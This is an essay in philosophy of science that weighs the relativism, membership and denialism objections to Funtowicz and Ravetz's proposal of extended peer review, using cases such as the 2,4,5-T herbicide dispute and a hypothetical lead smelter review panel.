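# Relativism and denialism objections to extending peer review beyond scientists

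## What extended peer review is and what its critics object to

Extended peer review lets non-scientists, such as patients, farmers, residents near a factory, journalists or campaigners, help judge the quality of the science behind a public decision. The best-known case for it is *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, by the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz (1993). The article had 6,027 citations on Google Scholar by January 2023, according to Kovacic and Biggeri (2023) in *Post-normal science 30 years on*, and it has influenced public bodies including the European Environment Agency. Some critics say that the proposal turns expertise into opinion, others that it has no rule for deciding who may join, and others that it gives organized denial a platform.

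### Ordinary peer review

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, defines peer review as the critical assessment of manuscripts by experts who are usually not on the journal's staff. Usually, an editor checks that a manuscript suits the journal and meets its formal standards, then invites reviewers. The reviewers read it independently and recommend whether to publish it. The editor decides, often after the scientists have revised the paper and the reviewers have read it again.

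*The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues, 2026) describes the first purpose of peer review as checking that research meets the standards of its field, so that its conclusions can count as valid. Reviewers should also help the scientists improve the paper, and they advise on whether it is original and important enough to publish. They are peers in the strict sense that they work on the same kind of problem, and they can tell from a terse report what its writers must have done in the laboratory and what they may have left out.

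Horbach and Halffman (2018), in *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, describe a long period in which a single editor or a small committee chose what to print, often by personal preference. Journals began to use outside reviewers regularly only after the Second World War, and *Nature* adopted the system as late as 1973. People still disagree about what peer review is for. Some count detecting error and fraud among its core functions, while others reply that it was never designed for that.

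Ordinary peer review has a poor record of catching errors. Augusteijn and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers of the same manuscript agreed only slightly more often than chance, and experiments in which reviewers missed even obvious mistakes. In their own experiment, 800 psychology academics and students rated the quality of a research abstract. Some versions contained a statistical reporting error, where the printed test result and its probability value did not match. The error made no difference to the ratings. Extended review should therefore be compared with ordinary review as it actually works, including its mistakes.

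### The proposal of 1993

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "normal" science to mean routine puzzle-solving within a framework that nobody questions. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought this routine fails for policy problems where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They adapted Kuhn's term and called the approach that such problems need *post-normal science*.

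Their main example is planning for a rise in sea level. The forecast depends on a causal chain that runs from human activity through the biosphere and the climate to the sea, and every link is uncertain. Harbour cities and homes in low-lying districts are at stake. Engineers would need to begin rebuilding long before anyone could check the forecast, so waiting for all the facts is also risky. Funtowicz adds in a later short guide to the subject that people will disagree about what to save and what to sacrifice.

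A diagram in the 1993 article places problems on two scales, one for uncertainty about the system and one for the stakes of the decision. Where both are low, Funtowicz and Ravetz speak of applied science, and standard techniques suffice. Professional consultancy lies further out, where a doctor or senior engineer must use judgment because each case is different. Post-normal science begins where either uncertainty or stakes are high. This does not quite agree with the four conditions, which seem to be required together. Cosmology, for example, is deeply uncertain but has low practical stakes, and it is hard to see why it should need outside reviewers. The sociologist Steven Yearley raised this difficulty, and Collins and Evans (2002) repeat it in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, a paper that proposes to redraw a boundary around expertise.

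Funtowicz and Ravetz also use the diagram to argue for bringing in outsiders, because more kinds of people judge quality at each step away from pure research. Only specialists judge pure research. In applied science, the users of a result judge it too, and they may see faults that the specialists had no reason to look for. For example, an average reading for a poison may be good enough for a regulator but hide the brief peaks that do the harm. Clients judge a consultant's work without sharing the consultant's training. Funtowicz and Ravetz present including everyone with a stake as the natural next step. They insist that they propose this because science cannot do its job on such problems without the extra critics, not out of a general wish for more democracy.

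The aim of the work also changes. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1994) wrote in *The worth of a songbird* that in post-normal science, "science is no longer imagined as delivering truth", and quality becomes the organizing principle instead. Quality here means, roughly, whether information is good enough for its intended use.

Funtowicz and Ravetz's worked example is the economist William Nordhaus's estimate of what a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost the United States. Nordhaus listed eleven effects and arrived at a total loss of 6.23 billion dollars a year, or 0.26 per cent of national income. Five of the eleven entries had no number. A sixth, the effect on farms, ranged from a loss of 10.6 billion to a gain of 9.7 billion, and Nordhaus's total used the midpoint. Using the whole range instead puts the total anywhere between a loss of about 16 billion and a gain of about 4 billion. Funtowicz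 and Ravetz object that two decimal places make the total look more reliable than it is, though they offer no better figure. A careful reader can make the same objection without being an economist. To make such weaknesses visible, they devised a notation, NUSAP, which attaches to every number its unit, its spread, a judgment of its reliability and a "pedigree" that records how it was produced.

### Who the new reviewers are and what they bring

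The *extended peer community* is the enlarged group that does this judging. Funtowicz and Ravetz define it as "all those with a stake in the dialogue on the issue". Its members bring *extended facts*, evidence that originates outside research: local knowledge, anecdotes, informal surveys, and official information that reached the public by unofficial means. Funtowicz and Ravetz grant that such people may lack theory and have interests of their own, but answer that experts often lack practical knowledge and have biases they do not notice.

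Collins and Evans retell a case that shows what a non-scientist can add. A British scientific advisory committee concluded that the herbicide 2,4,5-T was safe, provided that workers took the appropriate precautions. Farm workers replied that nobody could take those precautions in ordinary working conditions, and that the chemical was therefore not safe. The committee may have been right about all the toxicology, but its conclusion depended on whether workers could take the precautions, and the farm workers were the ones who knew. A review panel that included a farm worker could have learned this quickly.

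The farm workers had a stake in the answer and relevant experience. Under the 1993 definition, they qualify for extended peer review because of their stake. Much of the later dispute is about whether the benefit of including them came from their experience.

Funtowicz and Ravetz intend post-normal science to complement traditional kinds of science, not replace them, and they do not contest the expertise of qualified scientists within its accepted sphere. Some recent statements are bolder, such as Kovacic and Funtowicz's claim in *Post-Normal Science* that extended peer communities "co-create" scientific information as well as checking it. The 1993 article gives no method for choosing participants, no form for them to fill in, and no rule for handling disagreements between them and the scientists. People have since applied the name to residents' committees, focus groups and blog comment threads,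 which differ so much that an argument for or against one may not apply to the others.

### The three objections

*Relativism* is the view that a claim is true or justified only relative to a community's standards, and that no community's standards are better in themselves. Sociologists of science also use a *methodological* relativism, which is only a rule for research that accepted and rejected beliefs should be explained in the same way, without assuming which are true. Critics object that extended peer review depends on the first kind of relativism or leads to it. They argue that a toxicologist's finding becomes one opinion among several if quality replaces truth and if, under high uncertainty, "the distinction between expert and non-expert knowledge blurs", as Kovacic and Funtowicz put it. Kovacic and Funtowicz call this reading a misunderstanding and say that they reposition truth without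 rejecting it.

The membership objection is that the proposal gives no way to decide who belongs to the extended peer community. Nearly everyone has some stake in the climate or in a pandemic, and Collins and Evans complain that it is not obvious how anyone would set the criteria for inclusion or keep to them. Ravetz (2006) conceded part of this in *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, where he called the community an "essentially political idea" whose legitimacy still needed establishing. *Special issue on postnormal climate science* (2012), a post on Judith Curry's climate blog, used the term loosely, telling readers that they already belonged to the community by taking part in the blog.

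*Denialism* is the organized rejection of a well-supported finding, kept up by the appearance of scientific debate. Unlike ordinary dissenters, denialists care more about the show of a debate than its outcome. The denialism objection is that extended peer review helps them. A tobacco company has a stake in the dialogue on smoking, and a seat among the reviewers would give it the standing that its evidence could not. Ravetz himself added to this worry in 2010 when he proposed extending peer review to the blogosphere on a well-known climate-sceptic blog. Krauss, Schäfer and von Storch (2012), who recount the episode in their *Introduction* to a set of papers on post-normal climate science, deny that the idea is an instrument of sceptics, but Kovacic and Biggeri acknowledge a risk that people will use it disingenuously.

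Critics often make these charges together, but any one of them could hold while the others fail. If a town picks its reviewers by lot from the electoral roll, it has a clear rule of membership and a lobby would find the panel hard to pack, yet the panel might still treat every view of a measurement as equally good. If everyone concerned believes there is a fact about whether the water is safe, and no lobby has any interest in the matter, the organizers must still decide whether to invite only the people who drink the water or also those who fish in it ten miles downstream. And a panel that admits only people with doctorates, all of whom firmly believe in scientific truth, may still include two toxicologists paid by the manufacturer.

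Relativism and denial may be causally linked. *The Hidden Connection between Academic Relativists and Science Denial* (2021) treats whether relativism in universities can promote denial outside them as an empirical question. But the two differ in content, and the rhetoric of people who attack mainstream science is often the opposite of relativist. The climate sceptics Warren Pearce (2013) describes appeal to transparent and auditable scientific practice. Pearce asks whether that appeal is also a convenient way of working for those among them with political motives.

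### What different kinds of evidence can show

The objections call for different kinds of evidence. Argument can settle whether relativism follows from what Funtowicz and Ravetz wrote and whether a proposed membership rule is coherent, but not how often real panels go wrong.

A single well-documented case is enough to show that outsiders can correct experts, or that a denial campaign can capture a public forum. But case histories are a poor guide to how often either happens, because historians write up the striking cases, usually after everyone knows who was right.

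Experiments isolate causes better. A researcher can give the same material to groups with and without non-scientists, or show an audience a debate with and without a denier, and measure the difference. But experiments leave out the money, the years of persistence, and the participants whose livelihood depends on the result, which are most of what makes denialism organized. They therefore bear more directly on how people judge evidence than on how a campaign captures an institution.

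A charge of denialism presupposes a well-supported finding to deny, so it matters how far specialists agree. Surveys can measure that agreement, though agreement is not proof. Before running a survey, researchers must also decide who counts as an expert, which raises the membership problem again.

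## The argument that extension turns expertise into opinion

The charge of relativism is easiest to test as an argument in steps. Few critics set it out in full, but most versions amount to this:

1. Where facts are uncertain and stakes are high, reviewers should ask whether the science is of good quality, and leave aside whether it is true.
2. Quality is whatever the reviewing community accepts.
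3. The reviewing community is open to everyone with a stake in the issue.
4. So any opinion can count as good science, provided that enough of the reviewers accept it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender has to reject one of them. Funtowicz and Ravetz say that everyone with a stake belongs in the peer community, and they come close to saying that reviewers should set truth aside. The premise that quality is whatever the community accepts is the critics' interpretation, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether that interpretation is right.

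### Leaving truth aside

Critics can quote statements by Funtowicz and Ravetz that, read alone, might suggest the two had given up on facts. *Post-normal institutional identities* (Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli, 2017) begins with a passage in which Funtowicz and Ravetz declare that "invoking 'truth' as the goal of science is a distraction". Funtowicz writes in his short guide that post-normal science inverts the traditional domination of "hard facts" over "soft values".

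The remark about truth, however, concerns what reviewers should aim at. Suppose a town must decide this year how high to build a sea wall. Nobody can look up the sea level of 2090, but an engineer can check how good the tide records are and whether the modellers tried more than one assumption about melting ice. Reviewers who examine the quality of the forecast are asking questions that people can answer in time for the decision. Someone could recommend this while holding the ordinary view that there will be a true sea level in 2090, whether or not the forecast is right.

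Ravetz was attacking a "received faith" that he thought most people had absorbed. It holds that science is a truth-machine that makes no errors, a source of facts ready for use, and a method that gives every problem exactly one correct answer. Someone can reject all of this and still believe in truth, since saying that scientists make errors means that some of what they assert is false. Ravetz also denies that post-normal science has thrown truth out. He says that truth is real but complex, so applying the concept to an actual situation takes judgment. But a relativist could also call truth complex, and Ravetz says little about how a panel should tell a complex truth from a popular mistake, a difficulty he has acknowledged in the case of populist pseudo-science.

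Another objection is that the contrast with ordinary science is false. Nerlich (2021), in a blog post, quotes a commenter who describes spending weeks, months or even years trying to make sense of experiments that did not give the expected results. If researchers normally work like this and still want to know what is true, then uncertainty alone cannot be a reason to aim at something other than truth. Urgency is a better reason, because the town has to build before the inquiry is over.

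In 1997 the sociologist Peter Weingart criticized post-normal science for having no new epistemology, or account of what knowledge is and how people get it. This is a serious criticism of Funtowicz and Ravetz, the two philosophers who announced it as a new kind of science. But it is hard to reconcile with the charge of relativism, since a relativist account of knowledge would differ greatly from the one most scientists hold. If Weingart is right, Funtowicz and Ravetz changed who takes part in a decision but kept roughly the same theory of knowledge.

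The sociologist Agnieszka Karpińska (2021) similarly argues in *Wiedza, władza, niepewność*, a Polish article reworked from an English one of 2018, that officials and stakeholders who meet to reach a decision are doing politics, and that calling their procedure "science" gives it authority it has not earned. She also doubts that quality can replace truth as the aim of research. Researchers who try to do good work are usually trying to get their subject right, so the two aims are hard to separate.

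Ravetz had conceded much of this in a 2012 essay, which Karpińska quotes. He admitted that he and Funtowicz had never offered a serious discussion of quality, and he asked what quality could be other than popularity if it had nothing to do with truth. The only short definition he could give was "fitness for function", which he thought assumed much more than it explained.

### Whether acceptance makes quality

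Ravetz's question about popularity restates the critics' second premise. The idea that a community decides on quality could mean that its acceptance is what makes work good, or only that its acceptance is how people try to find out whether work is good. A jury's verdict settles whether the defendant goes to prison but not whether he did it, which is why there are courts of appeal. Ordinary peer review is similar. When psychologists gave the same ratings to abstracts with and without a statistical error, their ratings did not make the statistics correct.

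Funtowicz and Ravetz's own criticisms make sense only if acceptance is a fallible test of quality. In a 1992 article, which Karpińska recounts, they attack a practice they call GIGO, for "garbage in, garbage out", in which modellers play down the uncertainty in their inputs so that the outputs will look definite. They call this a new kind of pseudo-science, more impressive than the old kind only because it uses computers instead of magic. Yet plenty of qualified people accept such models. If quality were only a matter of acceptance, the models would be good by definition, and Funtowicz and Ravetz would have no grounds for criticising them. They also could not have objected to the decimal places in Nordhaus's estimate, which had satisfied other economists.

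NUSAP, Funtowicz and Ravetz's notation for numbers, supports the same conclusion. Its "pedigree" scores run from 0 to 4 and depend on how someone arrived at a figure. Funtowicz and Ravetz explain the idea by contrasting a number from exhaustive, detailed measurement with one that a random person gave over the telephone. A group's approval of the telephone number would not turn it into a measurement.

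Karpińska finds one awkward item in the pedigree table for statistics, which ranks negotiation above scientific method for defining terms and standards. This gives the critics less support than it appears to, because definitions are a special case. A statistical office has to decide whether someone who works two hours a week counts as unemployed, and it may do better to settle this with the people who will use the figures. Once they agree on a definition, they cannot negotiate how many people meet it.

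But people who claim to practise post-normal science seldom use the NUSAP notation. Anna Wesselink and Rob Hoppe reviewed about a hundred academic articles on the subject and, according to Karpińska, found that most discussed dialogue and stakeholder involvement but left out NUSAP. She adds that even when people use it, the system relies on participants, including amateurs, not to manipulate the scores. So the critics, though wrong about the theory, may be right about many of the panels. If a panel can judge quality only through discussion, its members may have little basis for their judgments beyond what the others will accept.

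Judging fitness for a function is different from taking a vote. A walker's map may be good enough for finding a pub but useless for laying a gas pipe. Whether it is good enough for the pipe depends on how accurate the map is and how much error the pipe-layers can tolerate, and a vote changes neither. Non-experts can still contribute, because they may know that the road has moved since the survey or that the contractor never digs as precisely as the plans assume.

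Some relativity remains, because people may disagree about the function. For example, a water company may have yearly averages for a pollutant in drinking water. The company wants to know whether it has kept within a legal limit on the yearly average, while parents want to know whether the water was safe on the days after heavy rain. The averages may be fit for the company's purpose but not for the parents'. This doesn't threaten expertise, because the company's chemist can agree with both verdicts once each side has said what it wants the figures for.

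### What opening the community changes

Opening review to non-scientists leads to the critics' conclusion only if reviewers' acceptance is what makes science good. If that were true, a board made up entirely of professors would be just as relativist, since whatever they accepted would be good science by definition. If it is false, a newcomer's assertion is one more claim to check. For example, a resident who reports that the smell from a factory is worst on Thursday nights gives the panel a reason to look at the factory's shift records.

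The relativism objection is therefore not really an objection to extension, although critics nearly always present it as one. Extension raises a worry about competence, because a large, mixed group might judge evidence worse than a small, trained one, even if every member believed in objective truth. Analyzing the word "quality" cannot settle whether this happens.

Scientists have no special knowledge of much of what outsiders want to discuss. Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli report a 2001 European study by Claire Marris and colleagues on public attitudes to genetically modified crops. People asked why anyone needed the crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and whether regulators were strong enough to stand up to large companies. Food safety was not prominent among their concerns, though defenders of the crops had assumed it was what worried the public. A toxicologist can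 say whether a protein is poisonous but has no particular authority on who will benefit from it. Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli include such matters in quality assurance, which for them covers the choice of question and the assumptions as well as the results. They borrow the name "Type 3 error" for a correct answer to the wrong question.

A panel can respect opinion on these subjects without compromising the toxicology. It does harm when it decides that the wrong people will benefit from a crop and then reports that the crop is unsafe. Funtowicz's talk of inverting facts and values is unhelpful here because it makes the two sound as if they compete for a single position. It would be clearer to say that the panel has two questions to answer, and that a firm answer to one does not answer the other.

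Karpińska's main criticism concerns power. Funtowicz and Ravetz tacitly assume that an open group will settle on the most effective solution, or at least on what the majority wants. She points out that one city mayor may have more influence than any number of local activists. Ravetz wrote in 1999 that achieving quality requires the participants to respect each other and to recognize that no side has a monopoly on truth. Karpińska finds this unjustifiably trusting, and she seems right. If anything, the critics overestimate how democratic the result would be, since in a badly run panel the opinion that counts as quality may be that of whoever controls the budget. Still, Ravetz's remark about monopolies is hardly relativist, because it implies that there is a truth and that any of the participants might have missed it.

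### Which relativism post-normal science needs

Suppose some residents believe the water from a well is making them ill, and the chemists at a company laboratory believe it is safe. A relativist about truth holds that the claim "the water is unsafe" is true for the residents' community and false for the chemists', and that there is no further fact about who is right. A relativist about justification can accept that the water either causes illness or does not, but holds that each group's belief is reasonable by its own standards and that nobody has a neutral way to rank those standards. A methodological relativist takes no position on whether the water is safe and asks only why each group believes what it does.

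Post-normal science does not require relativism about truth and would make little sense combined with it. Funtowicz and Ravetz want to include outsiders in peer review because outsiders notice faults that specialists miss. If the claim that a town's water is safe were true for chemists and false for residents, the chemists would have made no mistake for the residents to correct.

Relativism about justification is more tempting, but Funtowicz can ask for "the recognition of different legitimate perspectives and ways of knowing" without holding that all of them are equally good on every question. If they were, a panel could never prefer a blood test to a rumour. A farmer's view of how workers handle a chemical may be better than a toxicologist's, and her view of its effect on the liver worse. The pedigree scores also rank ways of arriving at a number, which nobody could do if they thought all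 standards were equally good. Funtowicz and Ravetz do need the more modest idea, which engineers and doctors use every day, that the amount of evidence people should demand depends on what they will use it for.

Methodological relativism comes from science studies, the field that examines how scientists produce knowledge. Michael Lynch (2017), in *STS, symmetry and post-truth*, traces it to the sociologist David Bloor, who introduced it in 1976 as the principle of "symmetry". Before Bloor, sociologists had tended to look for social causes only when a belief was mistaken, as though true beliefs needed no explaining. Lynch says that a sociologist who follows the principle suspends her convictions about the evidence only while she is explaining a controversy. She can think the chemists are right and still ask how they came to be believed.

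A reviewer cannot work by the rule of symmetry. Lynch stresses that a symmetrical explanation is not meant to resolve the controversy it describes, whereas people convene a review panel to find out which of the competing claims to rely on. Holman (2020), in *STS, Post-truth, and the Rediscovery of Bullshit*, complains that science studies gives no epistemic grounds for identifying people who are plainly bullshitters. This is a fair description of symmetry, which was not meant to identify them, but a method of peer review with the same gap would fail. Post-normal science therefore needs standards that methodological relativism cannot supply, and it has to break the rule of symmetry whenever it applies them.

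### The quarrel over "post-truth" politics

Some critics think that decades of academic work on the social side of science taught the public to distrust experts, and that any proposal to democratize expertise will add to the damage. The dispute grew heated after the Brexit referendum and the American election of 2016, the year Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" as its word of the year. The sociologist Steve Fuller urged science studies to claim the post-truth era as its own work and as the natural result of extending symmetry to everything.

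Sismondo (2017) argued in *Post-truth?*, an editorial for the journal *Social Studies of Science*, that making knowledge more democratic does not mean a "wholesale cheapening" of it. He wrote that research in science studies had shown how much equipment, effort, ingenuity and checking it takes to establish a fact, and that a Twitter account is not enough to make knowledge. When scholars in the field wrote that a scientific result could have been otherwise, they very rarely meant that it could easily have been otherwise. He also found the field's debates about the nature of expertise "oddly irrelevant" when voters were rejecting experts altogether.

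Collins and Evans, who had proposed a new boundary around expertise in 2002, replied with their colleague Martin Weinel that Sismondo was rewriting history. In *STS as science or politics?*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017) claim a "resonance" between the field and post-truth, meaning that the field's views were consistent with post-truth for much of the time, whatever anyone intended. They do not claim that the field caused post-truth politics. Before the 1970s, the usual account was that scientific work alone made scientific truth. Sociologists then showed that political work also went into it, which opened the subject to people who wanted more democratic control of science, and also to populists and the radical right.

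Sismondo had distinguished knowledge from post-truth by the labour that goes into it. Collins and colleagues' best point is that propaganda is hard work too, as was Joseph Goebbels's telling of the big lie. The amount of work therefore doesn't separate an epidemiologist from a well-funded lobbyist, and someone has to say what kind of work produces knowledge. They add that people in the field already believe in expertise when it matters, since they award degrees, referee each other's papers, and are horrified when oil companies pay for a fake controversy.

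Michael Lynch took Sismondo's side. He argued that Collins and colleagues had moved too easily from symmetry as a way of explaining beliefs to symmetry as a way of attacking experts, and he thought it "the height of hubris" to suppose that one academic field had given rise to the rhetoric of manufactured controversy. He also noted that many of the lies people complained of, such as those about the size of an inauguration crowd, had little to do with science and required no theory of knowledge. He conceded that if scholars in the field did use symmetry to disparage established science and promote its rivals, then misunderstanding was widespread in the field.

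Lynch is right about the logic, since a rule for explaining beliefs does not entail that they are equally well supported. But Collins and colleagues are surely right that a theory which treats every challenge to experts as a demand for inclusion gives no grounds for answering a populist with public support. They see an early instance of this problem in the dispute over the MMR vaccine. Advocates of extended peer review should take this warning seriously, and they can answer it as long as they keep a standard of quality that a popular claim might fail.

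Later contributors also disagree. The historian William Lynch holds that science studies anticipated post-truth by replacing epistemic causes with social ones. *Knowledge politics and post-truth in climate denial* instead defends social constructivism, the view that social processes shape what people count as fact, as useful for understanding how post-truth arose. *Post-truth, Anti-science, and the Science Wars* (2026) still asks whether the field should change its agenda.

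Michael Lynch asked whether any causal chain led from science studies to the tactics of climate sceptics. The available evidence falls short of showing one. In the early 1990s, the American sociologist Frederick Buttel and his co-workers applied social constructivism to climate research and concluded that the consensus on the greenhouse effect went beyond the data. They relied in part on a report from the Marshall Institute, a right-wing think tank, so here the influence ran from the sceptics to the sociologists. Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar in the field, reported in 1996 that companies in disputes over dioxin, alcohol and asbestos had asked her to help undermine their opponents' scientific credibility, which she did not do. Evidently some relativists argued much as denialists do, and some corporate lawyers saw a use for the field's methods. But tobacco companies were manufacturing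 doubt in the 1950s, well before Bloor wrote about symmetry, and might not have needed his ideas.

Bruno Latour, a founder of science studies, voiced this worry long before 2016. *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour 2004) quotes the Republican strategist Frank Luntz, who thought the scientific debate on global warming was closing against his party and told it to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Latour admits that he had spent part of his career doing the same. He had hoped to free the public from claims accepted as fact too early, and now found "dangerous extremists" using the same argument against evidence that could save lives. He called conspiracy theories an absurd deformation of his field's arguments, but still compared them to weapons smuggled to the wrong side.

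Latour says in this essay that he was not trying to "reverse course" or stop being a constructivist, though critics of science studies like to cite it as a recantation. He thought he had been wrong to believe that the only way to criticize a fact was to move away from it and study the conditions that made it possible. He wanted critics to get closer to facts and add to people's grasp of reality instead of subtracting from it.

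Latour's worry applies especially to Funtowicz and Ravetz, because they too ask reviewers to make uncertainty a primary issue. Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli note that interested parties routinely exaggerate uncertainty to block a policy and minimize it to promote one. Luntz needed doubt about only one side's figures. A reviewer who used NUSAP honestly would apply the same labels to an industry's estimate of the cost of regulation as to a climatologist's estimate of warming, and would not assume that an uncertain forecast must be too gloomy. Funtowicz and Ravetz also hold that when stakes are high, a town may have to act before the facts are settled, which is the opposite of what Luntz wanted people to conclude. But the notation can't ensure that reviewers question both sides equally. If nobody on the panel thinks to press the industry's economist as hard as the climatologist, the review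 will produce the one-sided doubt that Luntz needed.

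## The argument that there is no rule for who may join

An organizer who accepts that quality is more than popularity still has to decide whom to invite. Funtowicz and Ravetz would include everyone with a stake in the dialogue, and in his short guide Funtowicz describes "an ever-growing set of legitimate participants". She has no reason to turn anyone away under either description.

In the appendix to their 2002 paper, Collins and Evans complain that criteria for inclusion are missing. They argue in a note that if nothing defines an expert, there is no way to define anyone out, which "invites unlimited extension". A referee of the paper disagreed, insisting that the boundaries of expertise can be negotiable without everyone having a say in expert decisions. The referee seems right about the logic, since a boundary that people can renegotiate is still a boundary until they do. But the organizer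 still needs a principled ground for refusing someone. Without one, she will refuse people for worse reasons, such as the size of the room.

Yearley's objection about cosmology, which Collins and Evans repeat, also applies to the reverse case, where the stakes are high but there is little uncertainty. Some major industrial disasters are like this, and the need for outside reviewers is again unclear. If a boiler explodes because someone wired the safety valve shut, a great deal depends on the inquiry, but engineers can find the cause by ordinary methods.

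Yearley also pointed out that people can dispute whether a problem is post-normal. His example is genetically modified crops, whose risks one person might class as high and another as very high. In Funtowicz and Ravetz's scheme, this classification determines who may review the science. When a seed company calls the uncertainty low and campaigners call it high, they are therefore also arguing over whether the campaigners may take part. In their sympathetic study *The Ethos of Post-Normal Science*, Kønig, Børsen and Emmeche (2017) concede that people can disagree about how large the stakes and uncertainties are. They define the outside members as representatives of all relevant stakeholders, which leaves the organizer to decide who is relevant.

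Collins and Evans accept that the NUSAP notation might partly meet Yearley's concerns. It could help with uncertainty, because a poor pedigree for a crucial figure indicates high uncertainty, even if the company would prefer otherwise. The notation offers no comparable check on claims about the stakes.

Farrell (2011), in *Snow White and the Wicked Problems of the West*, defends Funtowicz and Ravetz by arguing that outsiders are already reviewing the science in such disputes, so the only question left is how to manage their review. Her examples are the clean-up of the heavily contaminated German city of Bitterfeld and the eviction of Maasai herders from wetlands in Tanzania. She treats post-normal science as a heuristic for understanding such situations and says it was never meant to resolve the contentious issues they raise. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to keep the public out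 of the argument altogether. It is less useful to an organizer with twelve seats to fill, who still has to decide which of the many people in a dispute should review the evidence. Since Funtowicz and Ravetz recommended extending peer review as well as describing it, they should also offer her guidance on whom to choose.

Yearley was himself fairly hopeful that extended peer review could work in practice. In *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* (2000), he applied Funtowicz and Ravetz's ideas to a local dispute about a computer model of air quality. Collins and Evans report his suggestion that focus groups could serve a similar purpose to extended peer review. Organizers of focus groups choose members without a general theory of membership. But a focus group only has to produce useful comments, and few people will compete for a place in one, so the lack of a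 rule matters less there than on a panel whose verdict could close a factory.

### Who decides who has a stake

If the organizer admits people with a stake, someone must judge whose stake is genuine. If she does it alone, critics will say that officials picked their own reviewers. If she asks a committee of stakeholders to do it, she must first decide who has a stake in the committee's choice, which raises the same problem.

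Political philosophers call the same difficulty in democratic theory the boundary problem. A people cannot vote on who belongs to it, because it would first need to know who could vote. A popular answer is the all-affected principle, which gives everyone affected by a decision a right to take part in making it. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) sets out the philosopher Robert Goodin's 2007 argument about what this principle implies.

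Often nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until someone has made it. Suppose one option would affect only Ann and the other only Bob. If only the people actually affected had the right to take part, the choice itself would determine who had the right to make it, which is absurd. Both should have a say, so the principle has to cover everyone the decision could possibly affect. But time or money spent on one thing could have gone to people anywhere in the world, so almost any decision could affect almost anyone. Goodin accepted this result, writing that in principle democrats ought to give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere".

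Goodin knew that this was impractical and suggested looking for the nearest feasible arrangement. Lagerspetz replies that the principle cannot be used to find it. If the whole human race cannot decide something, the next best choice is not necessarily the largest group that can. The reasons against asking everyone may also be reasons against asking a whole country when a village would be enough. An organizer who finds that everyone has a claim therefore needs some other principle to decide whom to include.

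In practice, an organiser might draw a circle on a map and invite the people inside it. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin argues that nearness was only ever a stand-in for what matters, which is how often, how deeply, how widely and how certainly people affect one another. It is a worse stand-in now that people affect each other so much at a distance. A circle may still be adequate for a noisy quarry, but not for a pesticide sold in forty countries.

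The regress looks less serious than the difficulty of drawing the line. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, imagine a monarch who sets fair voting rules just before resigning. The people then deliberate and vote unanimously under those rules. Their decision is democratic even though nobody voted on the rules, so a decision need not be democratic "all the way down". A review panel can stop the regress even more easily, because its members are looking for faults in the evidence, and a fault is real no matter who invited the person who found it. An official can therefore appoint the first members, publish her reasons, and hear appeals from those she left out.

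She still needs good reasons. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, argues that no general rule can supply them, because who should make a decision depends on what the practice is for. A university's choice of lecturer affects the job candidates more than anyone, but putting them on the appointing committee would be absurd, since the university is trying to get good teaching and research. Valentini also borrows Robert Nozick's example of rejected suitors. Someone's choice of spouse may affect them deeply, but they have no right to vote on it. The person choosing should be sensitive to their feelings but doesn't have to give them a say.

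Valentini's argument counts against Funtowicz and Ravetz's own rule. They say they want outsiders on the panel because science needs more critics. If so, the organizer should choose the people most likely to find faults, and a stake is useful mainly as a sign that someone has had reason to look closely. A stake would qualify people by itself if the purpose were to give them power over the outcome. That may be a good purpose, but Funtowicz and Ravetz say it is not their reason for extending review.

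### Five rules and one smelter

Suppose a company wants to double the output of a lead smelter on the edge of a town with 30,000 adults. Its consultants have modelled where the dust will settle and concluded that the soil in nearby gardens will stay below the safety limit. The council wants twelve people to review the model, and these six are among the possible members:

- a retired furnaceman, now living far away, who knows that the night shift used to bypass the filters when they clogged;
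- a soil chemist at a distant university;
- a grandmother who grows vegetables beside the smelter fence and feeds them to small children;
- a landlord with forty houses nearby, who will lose money if the report is bad;
- a cleaner who wipes grey dust off the school windowsills every week and has never thought it worth mentioning;
- a pamphleteer who maintains that lead in soil never gets into anyone's blood.

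If the council admits people with *a stake*, the grandmother, the landlord, the company and its workers all qualify. The furnaceman and the chemist do not, although they could probably do most to test the model. The pamphleteer may plausibly qualify too, because Funtowicz and Ravetz require only a stake "in the dialogue", and he has given years to it. Collins and Evans compare this with monetary policy. Anyone with savings or a mortgage has a stake in the interest rate, but in Britain a committee of economists sets it, and Collins and Evans saw little pressure in the United States to replace the head of the central bank with a more participatory process. People do not generally think that a stake in a technical judgment entitles them to help make it.

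*Being affected* is a circular test here, because who is affected depends on where the dust will fall, which is what the panel has to find out. If the consultants are right that the dust will harm nobody outside the fence, no neighbour qualifies on grounds of health, but if they are wrong, half the town may qualify. The council could admit everyone who might be affected, but then it would also have to consider people near foreign smelters that would take the extra work if this one did not expand. The rule still leaves out the furnaceman and the chemist. It also gives the strongest claim to small children, who cannot review anything, so an adult would have to speak for them. And as Lagerspetz points out, if people's rights to take part rest on their interests, it is not obvious that the rights should be equal, so the grandmother by the fence might deserve more of a say than someone two miles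 upwind.

A rule of *relevant knowledge* works much better. It admits the furnaceman, the chemist and the grandmother, who can report how often the children eat carrots straight from the ground. It keeps out the landlord and the pamphleteer, but it also wrongly excludes the cleaner, because neither she nor the council knows that her dust matters. The council has to decide what is relevant before the review begins, and it may overlook the same things as the consultants. The committee that declared 2,4,5-T safe with appropriate precautions might well have excluded farm workers under this rule, because it had not seen that nobody could take those precautions in everyday farm work. Collins and Evans themselves want expertise to be the test, including uncertified expertise.

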